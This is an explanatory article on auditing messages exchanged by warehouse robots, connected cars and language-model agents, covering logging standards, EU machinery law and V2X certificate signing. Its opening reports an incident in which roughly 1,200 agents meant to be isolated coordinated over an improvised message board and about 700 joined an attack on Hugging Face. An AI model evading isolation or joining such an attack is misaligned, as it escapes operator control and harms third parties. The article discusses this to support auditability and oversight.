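# Auditing the messages that robots, vehicles and AI agents send each other

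## What an agent fleet's messages are and how they can be recorded

Auditing agent messages means recording, reading and limiting what robots, vehicles and software agents send each other, so that people can establish what a group of machines did and who is responsible for it. Warehouse robots, connected cars and programs that run on language models all coordinate through such messages, and mostly no person reads them as they are sent. One reason to audit them is an incident described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In July 2026, according to the paper, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

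### Agents, messages and records

The word "agent" has no single definition. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use it for an AI system that pursues goals by using tools and acting on its environment, including by delegating tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds planning, and tasks whose outcomes are uncertain along the way. An audit needs a somewhat broader definition, because a bad message can also send a simple delivery robot into the wrong aisle. Here, an agent is any robot, vehicle or program that chooses actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction.

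A fleet is a set of agents that run at the same time and affect each other's work. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. A coordination channel is any route by which one agent's output reaches another agent and can change what that agent does. The route need not be designed for communication, so a shared folder where one program happens to find another's files counts, as does a radio link. An unapproved channel is one that the operator neither provided nor allowed.

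Many software agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) explains that extra software around the model turns its output into actions, such as running code or writing to another agent, and feeds the results back to the model.

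In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they do not. If the reward depends only on whether a group of agents finishes its task, training can strengthen any private shorthand that helps them finish. No person designs this shorthand or writes down what it means.

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers or acts. It can indicate how the model reached its output, though it may not give the real reasons. An auditor who has it can compare it with the message that followed.

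OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for messaging spans*, part of a shared set of rules for recording what software does, describes a message as an envelope with a body that may be empty. The body is the payload, and facts about it, such as sender, receiver, time and size, are metadata. If a fleet manager sends "take pallet 4417 to dock 3", those words are the payload, and the metadata might be "manager to robot 12, 09:14:03, 212 bytes". Metadata is cheaper to store and less intrusive than the payload. It can reveal a good deal, including patterns worth investigating, such as two robots suddenly exchanging a thousand messages an hour, but it can't show what the robots agreed.

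The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a log as a record of the events within an organisation's systems and networks. A useful fleet log records both messages and actions in time order. A trace links log entries from several agents through shared identifiers, so an auditor can follow one task across all of them. A transcript is the full record of one software agent's run, including its actions and, if the operator keeps it, its chain of thought.

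An audit is a formal review of whether a system or organisation follows the standards, policies or procedures that apply to it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing from auditability, which means that a system leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit to succeed. Most of the difficulty with agent fleets lies in auditability, because even a diligent auditor cannot check messages that nobody recorded.

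### Three layouts

How hard it is to record a fleet's messages depends first on the path they take. *DiLLS* (2026), a study of tools for diagnosing faults in groups of language-model agents, lists four architectures: hierarchical, centralised, decentralised and shared message pool. These categories sort agents by who controls whom, but an auditor cares more about where a recorder could be placed. By that measure, a hierarchy is a set of nested central managers, and direct links and shared pools raise similar problems. Broadcasting to whoever is nearby needs a separate category.

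In the central-manager layout, every message passes through one point, so one recorder there captures nearly everything the agents officially exchange. The German car industry association's specification VDA 5050, *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), uses this layout. A central program named fleet control sends orders to the robots, and each robot reports its state back. Groups of language-model agents are often arranged the same way, with an orchestrator that splits up a job and assigns the pieces to specialists. According to *InconLens* (2026), the orchestrator keeps a global view of progress, and its messages amount to a compact summary of the whole run. This compactness is also a weakness, because if a specialist makes a mistake but reports success, the central log contains only the report of success. The specialist's own log may explain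 little, since Reid and colleagues observe that specialists generally cannot see the full task.

Connected vehicles are the usual example of broadcasting to whatever is nearby. A car transmits its position and speed by radio, and any receiver within range can pick up the message. A sample is easy to record, since a roadside receiver can listen without permission from the car's manufacturer. It is close to impossible to record everything, because the set of receivers changes from second to second, no relay carries all the messages, and the sender has no list of which receivers picked them up. To reconstruct a near miss at a junction, an investigator would need logs from several vehicles, perhaps of different makes, with synchronized clocks.

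*AgentsNet* (2025) reproduces part of this situation with language models that exchange messages only with their immediate neighbours in a network, in synchronised rounds and without a central controller. Any group-wide strategy has to develop through those local exchanges. Unlike radio broadcasts, the messages have named recipients, but an auditor faces the same problem, because one agent's log can be perfect and still contain no sign of the strategy. The researchers could see the whole network because they ran it, but nobody has that view of the messages exchanged on a public road.

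When agents message each other directly, the number of possible links grows with the square of the fleet's size. A fleet of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 50 agents have 1,225 possible links, compared with 50 if each agent talks only to a manager. Some of these systems also let agents discover and contact others they did not know about at the start, so the operator may not have a list of links to monitor. The practical remedy is to put a recorder in every agent, but the record is then complete only if every recorder works.

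Messages sent through shared storage look easier to record. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), the agents communicate only through a board that all of them can read and write to. A recorder on the board would capture every official message if it stored each write as it happened. A copy of the board made at the end of the run would omit anything an agent had overwritten or removed.

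Deciding what counts as a message is the harder problem. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) describes coding agents that claim work from a queue and build on each other's findings. Their shared progress includes the state of the code repository as well as text, so agents can coordinate when one changes a file and another reads it and adjusts its work. A log of text messages would not record this coordination.

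### From request to effect: the pallet

Suppose a warehouse needs pallet 4417 at dock 3. Fleet control chooses robot 12 and sends it an order. Under VDA's specification, the order contains a numbered sequence of points and the stretches between them, which make up the route, and any actions to perform. A relay server called a broker passes the order to the robot over a wireless network. The robot accepts it, drives the route, carries out the actions and reports its state as it goes. This can be recorded in four places: at the sender, in transit, at the receiver, and in the resulting action.

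A log at the sender shows that fleet control produced the order, and when, but not that the order was delivered. Under VDA's specification, implementers should expect lost messages. Orders are sent with "best effort" delivery, which means the broker does not confirm or repeat a message, so the sender's log can contain a correct order that no robot received.

Logging messages in transit, at the broker, covers the whole fleet from one place and does not depend on the robots' own logs being accurate or well maintained. But if the sender encrypts the payload, the broker may have only metadata to store. A record of messages passing through a relay also does not by itself connect a sender's action with a receiver's. OpenTelemetry therefore recommends that the sender attach a "creation context", an identifier that travels with the message to its destination, if possible in a form that no relay can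 change. Without that identifier, an auditor must match the senders' log entries to the receivers' by time and guesswork.

The same conventions distinguish three events at the receiver. Receiving a message means obtaining it from the relay, processing it means acting on the information in it, and settling it means notifying the relay that processing succeeded. The distinction matters in a dispute because a log that records only receipt could suggest that a robot handled an order to stop when the robot never processed the order.

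The audit is ultimately about the resulting actions, such as wheels turning, a load sensor registering weight or someone scanning a barcode at dock 3. The best evidence of an action comes from an instrument that does not depend on the agent, because the robot's report that it has delivered the pallet is itself a message. Under VDA's specification, a robot that loses its connection keeps its order and continues to the last point that fleet control has released, so for a while it moves with no message traffic to explain the movement.

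Comparing the four places is more informative than studying any one of them. An order logged as sent but not as received suggests a lost message. An action with no recorded message before it is harder to interpret, because the robot may be responding to its own sensors, finishing an old order, or acting on a message from an unrecorded channel.

### Four questions to put to a record

Auditors can check whether a record is complete, unaltered, readable by a person, and accurate, meaning that it matches what the agents did. A record can pass three of these tests and fail the other, as the pallet example shows.

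| Property | A record that fails | Closest condition in Nian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The log has the order to move the pallet but lacks the cancellation ten seconds later. | Action recoverability; lifecycle coverage |
| Unaltered | After a collision, someone changes the time of the order, and the file has no sign of the edit. | Evidence integrity |
| Readable | The log has every byte that two robots exchanged, and nobody can work out what the bytes meant. | Record fidelity, a measure within action recoverability |
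| Accurate | The log has the pallet at dock 3, and the pallet is at dock 5. | No separate condition |

Nian and colleagues set five conditions for an audit whose verdict can be defended. Besides those in the table, they require policy checkability (the auditor can decide from the record whether the system broke a rule) and responsibility attribution (the auditor can tell which component, or chain of components, was responsible). Both depend heavily on completeness, which a large log doesn't guarantee. For example, suppose no robot may enter aisle 6 without a supervisor's approval. If the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't decide from it whether a robot broke the rule, and a million more entries of the same type won't help. They prove this as a general proposition and concede that it "is not a deep result", but it is useful to know before choosing what to store.

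They also give an example of an omission that is easy to miss. An agent queries customer records and sends an email. The log records both actions, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent rewrote it and tried again, or that a person approved the second attempt. From the two entries, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or got around them.

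Their scheme seems too coarse to assess the readability of messages between agents. They argue that no sixth condition is necessary because record fidelity, the share of required fields that survive for each action, largely covers interpretability. But a message can survive in full and still be unreadable, particularly if its form arose in training or if it consists of numbers from inside a neural network. Accuracy also needs its own question, because an intact record can be false. A tamper-evident log makes changes to an entry detectable after it is written, but it doesn't show whether the entry was true when written.

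### Logging, inspecting and restricting

Logging means storing messages and actions. Inspecting means that a person or program reads them, live or afterwards, to look for something. Restricting means limiting who may write to whom, in what form and how much, or holding a message or action until someone approves it. Operators can do any one of these without the others. For example, a company may keep months of logs that nobody opens. Nian and colleagues judge that AgentSpec and AGrail, two research tools for controlling agents as they run, block dangerous actions but keep no lasting evidence of having done so.

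Doing all three together need not be slow. The same authors report tests of Aegis, a program that sits between a language model's choice of a tool and the execution of that choice. It scans each request, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed record. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless requests (1.2 per cent). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, whereas the model itself typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. The delay figure is more reliable than the attack result, because 48 hand-picked attacks are weak evidence of how Aegis would perform against an adversary who adapts. Aegis records which agent made a request but not the full chain of delegation that led to it. This matters in a fleet, where the message that started the trouble may have been sent several agents earlier in the chain.

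Inspecting messages afterwards cannot replace a log that was never kept. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signature in each agent's wording, so that an auditor with the key can later work out which agent wrote which part of a joint text. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed between 82 and 87 per cent of word fragments correctly. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution was between 21.5 and 24.5 per cent, compared with at most about 4 per cent for competing methods. This is better than having no attribution, but it is a weak basis for assigning blame. The method also cannot check whether agents followed a policy, nor can it repair a record that someone has altered.

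### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Technical standards specify what a conforming product should record, but they do not prove that any product conforms. VDA describes its specification as optional and non-binding, and OpenTelemetry still labels its messaging conventions as in development. Similarly, a duty to keep logs under law or official guidance does not prove that the logs exist or that anyone could use them.

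Incident reports show that something can happen outside a planned experiment, and they often describe the sequence of events in detail. They don't show how often it happens, and they depend on how much access investigators get. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but some of the timestamps they worked with were reconstructed, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published. They state that, apart from the cases they flag, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

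Studies of recorded conversations can measure how common a pattern is, but only within the sample and on the channels that someone recorded. Controlled experiments are better for identifying causes, because researchers can change one condition and hold the rest steady. However, the agents in them usually face small, artificial tasks, and conditions in a warehouse or on a motorway may differ in ways that change the result. Mathematical results apply to every system that meets their assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet, but someone has to examine a particular fleet to find out whether it meets them.

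## What warehouse robot standards put on record

In principle, warehouse robots should be easy to audit, because all their orders come from fleet control and their messages have named fields with agreed meanings. VDA 5050, the interface in the pallet example, is meant to let a single fleet control run robots from different manufacturers. Its message format therefore has to be one that rival manufacturers can all implement, so an auditor can learn to read it too.

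The current version of VDA 5050 is 3.0.0, dated March 2026. VDA (2026) announced on 20 April that it is the first version to take account of freely navigating robots, which plan their own paths instead of following fixed lines. The more a robot decides for itself, the less an auditor can learn from its orders about where it went.

### The messages and their fields

The messages are text in JSON, a common format that pairs each value with a field name. They travel over MQTT, a protocol in which senders publish to named "topics" on a broker and receivers subscribe to the topics they need. A recorder can therefore subscribe like any other participant, if the broker's access rules allow it. Every message starts with the same header: a counter, a timestamp, the protocol version, and the robot's manufacturer and serial number. VDA defines these main types:

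| Message | Sender | Main content | When sent | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Fleet control | Order and update numbers, route, actions | When there is a new or longer route | Best effort |
| Instant action | Fleet control | Commands to carry out at once, such as pause or cancel | As needed | Best effort |
| State | Robot | Current order, last point reached, remaining route, load, battery, errors, operating mode | On listed events, and at least every 30 seconds | Best effort |
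| Connection | Robot, or the broker on its behalf | Online, offline, hibernating or broken | When the connection changes | At least once |
| Factsheet | Robot | Dimensions, speed limits, supported actions | On request | Best effort |

"At least once" means the sender repeats a message until the other side acknowledges it, so duplicates are possible but silent losses are unlikely. Only connection messages are sent this way. Orders are acknowledged indirectly, because a robot that receives one must send a state message with the number of the order it now holds. If that number never appears, fleet control can send the order again.

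Fleet control marks each point and stretch of a route as released or not released. The robot may drive the released part and must stop at its end unless fleet control extends it. Fleet control can still change the rest, which is only a plan. It can't take back a released stretch by sending an update, because the robot may already have driven it. It can try to cancel the whole order, but VDA considers that unreliable because the cancellation travels over the same wireless network.

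The messages also record some permissions. Fleet control can define a zone that robots may enter only after asking, and it answers each request with "granted", "queued", "rejected" or "revoked". For the rule about aisle 6 in the previous section, these answers would give an auditor the missing field if the approval comes from fleet control. If a human supervisor has to approve, an auditor cannot tell from the messages whether one did.

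### What the messages leave out

The counter in the header is the best way to detect lost messages. The sender raises it by one for each message on a topic, whether or not anyone receives the message. If a robot's state messages jump from 530 to 532, one is missing. The counter doesn't show what the missing message contained, and if the latest message is lost, there is no gap until another arrives. When a robot loses its network connection, the broker publishes a connection message that the robot prepared when it connected. The timestamp and counter in that message are always out of date, so an auditor should use the time at which it arrived.

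Each state message is a snapshot that replaces the last. Robots may combine related events into one message. They clear the results of an order's actions when they accept the next order, and VDA recommends that fleet control clear finished instant actions as soon as it practically can. A recorder that keeps only the latest state therefore loses most of the history. The latest position can also be out of date. On a long stretch where nothing else triggers a report, a robot could go 30 seconds without sending one, and at 1.5 metres per second it would travel 45 metres in that time. A separate topic can transmit positions more often, but it is optional, and the company that installs the system chooses the rate.

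The timestamps come from each sender's own clock, and VDA sets no maximum error for those clocks. If two robots' clocks differ by a few seconds, a log can list their arrivals at a crossing in the wrong order.

Manufacturers can add their own actions, which the factsheet describes in free text. *What is the VDA 5050?*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which leads the technical development, describes the interface as "highly flexible" for such manufacturer-specific capabilities. This flexibility makes orders harder to audit, because an auditor who finds an action called "profile_7" with the value 3 needs the manufacturer's documentation to interpret it. Robots can also send arbitrary additional information, which fleet control may use only for display and debugging. Fixed fields leave much less room for hidden content than free text does, but custom actions and additional information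 still leave some.

VDA excludes cybersecurity from the specification. The header has no signature, and VDA warns that a robot can't verify who sent an instant action. An auditor therefore has to rely on how the operator configured the broker and stored the log to tell whether the record is unaltered and whether a command came from fleet control. Fleet control can also ask a robot to write its own log report and tell it why, and the robot replies with the report's name. But VDA doesn't define what the report contains or how long the robot must keep it, and a robot without enough free space may fail to store it.

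The largest omission is the reason for an order. VDA requires fleet control to detect and resolve deadlocks, in which robots block each other, but leaves the method to the system's developer. An order can include a plain-language description for display, but the description doesn't have to give the reason for the order. An auditor can therefore see from the log that robot 12 took the long way round, but not whether the short way was closed, reserved for a more urgent job, or overlooked. Similarly, if someone takes over a robot by hand, the robot reports the change of mode, but not who made it or why.

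### A blocked crossing

Suppose crossing X has neighbouring points W to the west, N to the north and E to the east, and point R lies beyond E. Robot 12 is travelling from W through X to E. Robot 7 has to go the other way, from R through E and X to W. They end up facing each other, and neither can move. An investigator has fleet control's log, which contains the orders it sent and the states it received, and the clocks are synchronised.

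| | Time | Message | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:00 | Order message 41, to robot 12 | Job A, update 0: W and X released, E planned |
| 2 | 09:14:08 | State message 530, from robot 12 | Job A, update 0: stopped at X, E planned |
| 3 | 09:14:09 | Order message 42, to robot 12 | Job A, update 1: X and N released |
| 4 | 09:14:10 | Order message 17, to robot 7 | Job B, update 0: R and E released, X and W planned |
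| 5 | 09:14:18 | State message 902, from robot 7 | Job B, update 0: stopped at E, X and W planned |
| 6 | 09:14:38 | State message 531, from robot 12 | Job A, update 0: stopped at X, E planned |

Robot 12 is on X and still routed to E, while robot 7 is on E and needs X. Line 3 shows that fleet control had a workable plan to turn robot 12 off to the north and then bring robot 7 through. In line 6, robot 12 still holds update 0, so it never took up the new route. Its two state messages have consecutive numbers, so the log isn't missing a message between them in which the robot accepted the update or reported an error.

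The most likely cause is that order message 42 was lost on the way. The robot's software may instead have received the message and silently dropped it. A second log, at the broker or on the robot, would help distinguish the two cases. Fleet control also contributed to the blockage by sending in robot 7 one second after the update, without waiting for robot 12 to confirm. Whether that was a mistake depends on traffic rules that the messages don't include.

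Without line 3, the other five lines fit two different histories. In one, fleet control ordered robot 12 to turn north but the wireless network lost the message, which points to poor radio coverage. In the other, fleet control sent robot 12 no order and sent robot 7 straight towards it, which points to a defect in the scheduling software. Different companies may be liable in each case. If fleet control later sends robot 12 order message 43, the jump from 41 will show that a message is missing, but an investigator still won't know that it contained the turn.

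Public accounts of real collisions contain far less detail. The online grocer Ocado attributed a fire at its Erith warehouse in July 2021 to a collision between three robots. An outsider cannot tell from this what part the orders, the sensors or the scheduling played.

### Traffic negotiation in other interfaces

Open-RMF, an open-source system for coordinating robot fleets from different vendors in one building, puts some of the missing reasoning into the messages. Each fleet has an adapter that posts its robots' intended routes to a shared traffic schedule. When two routes conflict, the adapters exchange proposals and counter-proposals, and a separate component called the judge picks a combination of them. In the crossing example, an auditor with those messages could see that robot 7's fleet adapter had proposed waiting and that the judge had picked another plan. The operator has to store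 the negotiation, because the schedule holds current and intended routes but doesn't keep rejected ones. The auditor would still need an explanation of the judge's choice, but would have the alternatives on record.

The interoperability standard from MassRobotics, a robotics innovation hub in Boston, is narrower. It lets robots from different vendors report their identity, location and status so that they can share a floor, but it has no messages for giving orders or negotiating right of way. A log of this traffic would show both robots stopped at the crossing, and perhaps where each was heading, but nothing like lines 1, 3 and 4.

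For an audit, the useful difference between these standards is how much of the decision passes through messages. The MassRobotics standard exposes the robots' condition, VDA 5050 adds the commands, and Open-RMF adds part of the negotiation between fleets.

### Learned planning behind readable orders

If the traffic rules are ordinary program code, an investigator can at least ask for them, read a rule such as "the robot with the older order goes first", and check it against the log. This is harder when the planner relies on a trained model.

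*DeepFleet* (2025) describes a set of foundation models (large models trained on broad data for use in many tasks) that Amazon Robotics intended to help coordinate and plan for robot fleets. Amazon Robotics trained them on the positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of robots in Amazon warehouses worldwide. When Amazon announced DeepFleet in July 2025, it said that its whole fleet had one million robots and that it expected the models to improve travel time by 10 per cent.

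The researchers compared four designs, which differ mainly in how they represent a warehouse. The robot-centric model processes one robot and its surroundings at a time. The robot-floor model relates all the robots to the floor through cross-attention, a mechanism that learns which parts of one set of inputs matter to another. The image-floor model represents the fleet as a multi-layered image and processes it much as an image-recognition system would. The graph-floor model represents the warehouse as a network of connected places and tracks it over time.

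The robot-centric and graph-floor models showed the most promise at predicting the fleet's behaviour, and further experiments showed that both could use more data effectively as they grew. The results favour designs built around local interactions between robots, which makes sense because warehouse congestion starts with a few robots getting in each other's way. Because the results are about prediction, they don't show how often a forecast changes an order or whether people can explain the change afterwards.

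VDA's message format illustrates the consequence for an audit, whatever format Amazon uses. Suppose that fleet control sends robot 12 on a longer route because a model predicts a jam at X in 40 seconds. The order would have the same fields as one produced by a simple rule and be just as readable. If the jam never happens, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the forecast was wrong or the detour prevented the jam.

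An operator could narrow this gap by storing the model's version, inputs and forecast under the same order and update numbers that the robot receives. An auditor could then rerun the model to reproduce the decision and test whether different inputs would have led to a different route, but still wouldn't have the kind of reason a rule provides. Data volume is a weak excuse for not storing these records, since Amazon already collects enough movement data from its fleet to train these models.

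### What EU machinery law requires

VDA 5050 requires none of this logging. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, imposes some duties on the design of machines sold or put into service in the EU. It covers autonomous mobile machinery, which includes warehouse robots. Its logging clauses concern safety and tampering much more than everyday coordination.

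A machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration. Its control system must keep a tracing log of intervention data and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on the market or into service. That log must remain enabled for five years after each upload.

Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that operate with some autonomy must also be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems. The data must be kept for one year after collection. The stated purpose of both retention periods is exclusively to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. These clauses don't give injured workers or insurers a right of access to the data.

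The blocked crossing would probably fall outside all of them. Nobody altered any software, and routing is not a safety function if the robots rely on their own scanners to prevent collisions. For the same reason, the one-year rule probably wouldn't cover a learned planner like the one in the detour example. So an operator could comply fully and still have no record of the six messages a day later.

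The regulation is stricter about what people can see live. Where a supervisory function is relevant, the supervisor must receive alerts about dangerous situations and information giving "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. The machine must not be able to run while that function is inactive. Completeness and accuracy are close to two of the four properties of a good record, but the clause sets no retention period, so a screen that stores nothing could satisfy it.

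The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. A paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly notes that it also repeals the older Machinery Directive on that date. In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), some manufacturers asked the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity provisions to December 2027, citing costs and a shortage of experts. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the request covers the clauses on protection against corruption and on the five-year tracing log, and the proposed date is 11 December. The consolidated text of 29 May 2026 lists no amendment granting the postponement.

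The manufacturers' complaint is partly justified, because the technical standard that should tell them how to comply is late. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists prEN 50742, on protecting machines against corruption, as a draft dated March 2026. The draft covers the design of tracing logs and the collection of evidence. Without a finished standard, two manufacturers could interpret "evidence of an intervention" differently, and an authority that asked both for their logs might get records it could not compare.

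More duties may follow for machines that use AI. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, explains that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the EU AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the new requirements will concern AI systems that count as high-risk because they are safety components. Anti-collision systems are an obvious candidate, but a model that only chooses which robot goes first may not be covered.

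## What vehicle-to-vehicle standards sign, discard and report

Connected cars have no central manager, like a warehouse's fleet control, that keeps a copy of what they broadcast. Engineers designed the US and European systems so that receivers could check that a message came from an approved device, without anyone being able to work out whose car sent it. As a result, safety messages are easy to read and hard to forge, but an investigator who wants past messages from a particular junction will usually find that nobody kept them.

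### The two safety messages

The engineering standards body SAE International (2024) defines the US format, the Basic Safety Message, in its standard J2735. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2026) defines the European equivalent, the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM), in a specification whose latest version is dated May 2026. A receiving car compares the sender's position and movement with its own, estimates the risk of a collision and warns the driver if necessary.

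| | Basic Safety Message | Cooperative Awareness Message |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Temporary number | Station number and type of road user |
| Order and time | Message counter, time | Time at which the car measured its position |
| Position and movement | Latitude, longitude, elevation, accuracy, speed, heading, steering angle, acceleration, brakes | Position, heading, speed and other fast-changing data |
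| Vehicle | Size | Dimensions, role (such as ambulance), lights |
| Possible additions | Path history | Predicted path, lane, pedal positions |
| Rate | Up to 10 a second | 1 to 10 a second |

The core of the US message is compact. Kitt, a software library that builds these messages, represents most of the fields as whole numbers, which leaves little room for hidden content.

A European car checks at least ten times a second whether to send a CAM. It sends one if, since the last message, its heading has changed by more than 4 degrees, its position by more than 4 metres, or its speed by more than 0.5 metres per second. Otherwise it sends one every second. When the radio channel is crowded, the car may have to wait longer between messages, but never more than a second.

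This variable rate makes gaps hard to interpret. The US message has a counter, like the header in VDA 5050, but the CAM has none, so an auditor often can't tell a lost message from one the car had no reason to send. The time fields in both formats also reset about once a minute, so a recorder also needs to store the full time of receipt. ETSI's specification does not cover the precision of the cars' clocks. ETSI also forbids receivers to forward a CAM, so a message cannot be recovered unless a receiver in direct range stored it.

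Researchers who simulate this traffic usually assume that a message takes up 200 to 400 bytes. At 300 bytes, 100 vehicles that each send ten messages a second produce:

100 × 10 × 300 = 300,000 bytes per second

That is about 1.1 gigabytes an hour, or 26 gigabytes a day. A roadside computer could store this easily. The radio channel is a tighter limit, because the same traffic uses 2.4 megabits per second, or 40 per cent of a 6-megabit channel.

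Ten messages a second is also a worst case. *Cooperative Awareness Messages’ Generation Frequencies, Trigger Distributions, and Pseudonym Changes* (Bauder, Kubjatko and Schweiger, 2023) reports on the messages three Volkswagen models sent on public roads around Ingolstadt, Germany. The cars averaged 2.95 messages a second in towns, 4.89 on rural roads and 7.26 on the motorway. At the urban rate, 100 cars would produce about 0.3 gigabytes an hour. Each car made the trip only once, with the same driver. The cars also met few other equipped vehicles, so the averages don't reflect what happens on a crowded channel.

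### How a car signs a message

The standard IEEE 1609.2 sets the format for signed messages and certificates in the US, and Europe has a closely related one. A certificate is a digital document in which an authority vouches for a device's public key. Only the device holds the matching private key, and anyone can use the public key to check a signature made with the private one. Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, describe how the US design uses them ("V2X" means vehicle-to-everything):

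1. The sending car computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the message together with the certificate it is using.
2. It signs the hash with its private key and broadcasts the message and signature. It may attach the full certificate to only some messages, to save space.
3. The receiving car checks that the certificate leads back to a trusted root authority, that it permits this type of message, and that nobody has revoked it.
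4. It verifies the signature, then decides whether to warn the driver.

Because the hash covers the certificate, an attacker can't present someone else's signed message under a different certificate. An auditor therefore needs the recorder to keep signatures and certificates as well as position data. If a message's certificate arrived a moment before the message and the recorder did not save that certificate, the auditor may be unable to verify the message later.

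A valid signature shows that the holder of an approved key produced the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true. A car with a faulty satellite receiver will still validly sign a message that gives the wrong position.

### Why the certificates keep changing

If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with radio receivers in two places could recognise it at both. Cars therefore sign with pseudonym certificates, which contain no real-world identifier, and switch between them, for example every five minutes. Brecht and colleagues propose giving each car a one-to-three-year supply of certificates, with at least 20 valid for each week.

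An earlier US trial used a separate certificate for every five-minute period, or 105,120 a year for each car. A car on the road for less than an hour a day would waste more than 95 per cent of them. The weekly batch saves storage, but it lets someone who extracts the keys from one car pose as 20 cars at once.

Revoking a car's certificates is difficult under this scheme because a three-year supply contains 3,120 of them, and a public list naming each one would be far too long. Brecht and colleagues solve this by putting a linkage value, a 9-byte number, in every certificate. A car's linkage values look unrelated to anyone without the secrets used to generate them. Two separate organisations, called linkage authorities, hold those secrets.

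Each linkage authority *x* (1 or 2) starts with a random secret seed for the car. Every week *i*, it derives a new seed *ls* from the previous one:

*ls*ₓ(*i*) = first 16 bytes of SHA-256( *id*ₓ ‖ *ls*ₓ(*i* − 1) )

Here *id*ₓ is the authority's own identifier and ‖ joins two strings together. SHA-256 is a hash function that is easy to compute forwards and, in practice, impossible to reverse. From the weekly seed, the authority derives a "pre-linkage value" for each certificate *j* in that week's batch:

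*plv*ₓ(*i*, *j*) = first 9 bytes of [ *E*( *ls*ₓ(*i*), *id*ₓ ‖ *j* ) ⊕ ( *id*ₓ ‖ *j* ) ]

*E* encrypts its second input with the seed as the key. The symbol ⊕ (exclusive or) compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The authority that issues the certificate then combines the two values:

***lv*(*i*, *j*) = *plv*₁(*i*, *j*) ⊕ *plv*₂(*i*, *j*)**

A shortened example uses four bits instead of 72. If the first authority supplies 1011 and the second supplies 0110, the linkage value is 1101. Someone who knows only 1011 learns nothing about the linkage value, because each possible value from the second authority would give a different result.

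### Revoking a car without tracking it

Several organisations have to cooperate to revoke a car, and each holds only part of the information:

| Organisation | What it holds | What it can't tell alone |
|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | The car's long-term enrolment certificate and a hash of each certificate request | Which pseudonym certificates the car received |
| Pseudonym certificate authority | The pseudonym certificates, their linkage values and the request hashes | Which car received them |
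| Each linkage authority | Its own seeds and pre-linkage values | The final linkage values |
| Misbehaviour authority | Reports from other cars | Which car a certificate belongs to |

The registration authority shuffles each car's certificate requests with other cars' requests, then passes them on one at a time. The certificates come back encrypted, so the authority can deliver them but not read them. A separate proxy hides the car's network address, which might reveal the car's location.

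When several cars report false messages, the misbehaviour authority asks the pseudonym certificate authority for the encrypted pre-linkage values behind the reported certificates. It then asks one linkage authority, which can answer just yes or no, whether two of these values belong to the same car.

If the misbehaviour authority decides to revoke the car, it gets the request hash from the pseudonym certificate authority and sends it to the registration authority. The registration authority blocks the car from getting new certificates and returns pointers to the car's two chains of seeds, but doesn't disclose the enrolment certificate. Each linkage authority then supplies its seed for the current week, and the misbehaviour authority publishes both. Every other car can compute the revoked car's linkage values from these two seeds and reject its messages.

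The published seeds expose the car's certificates for the current week and later, but none from earlier weeks. This protects a driver whose car merely developed a fault. But an investigator with a month of recorded messages can't use the revocation list to identify those the car sent three weeks before it was revoked.

Storage and delivery both limit the scheme. Brecht and colleagues assume that every car can store at least 10,000 revocation entries, about 400 kilobytes. That would cover 0.004 per cent of the 250 million cars they use in another calculation. Cars also have to receive the list in time to use it. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes frequent, bandwidth-intensive list updates as impractical in highly mobile networks. Cars could help by passing the list to each other. Brecht and colleagues cite a simulation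 in which a list spread this way from a single roadside unit to the whole Zurich area within a few hours.

### Who can identify a sender

The designers avoided creating any single record that pairs a car with all its pseudonyms. The registration authority and the pseudonym certificate authority could together match a certificate to a car. The two linkage authorities together, or one of them with the pseudonym certificate authority, could link all of one car's certificates. Brecht and colleagues therefore require separate organisations to run these authorities. A match identifies only a device, and finding the car's owner would presumably require the manufacturer's or the registration office's records.

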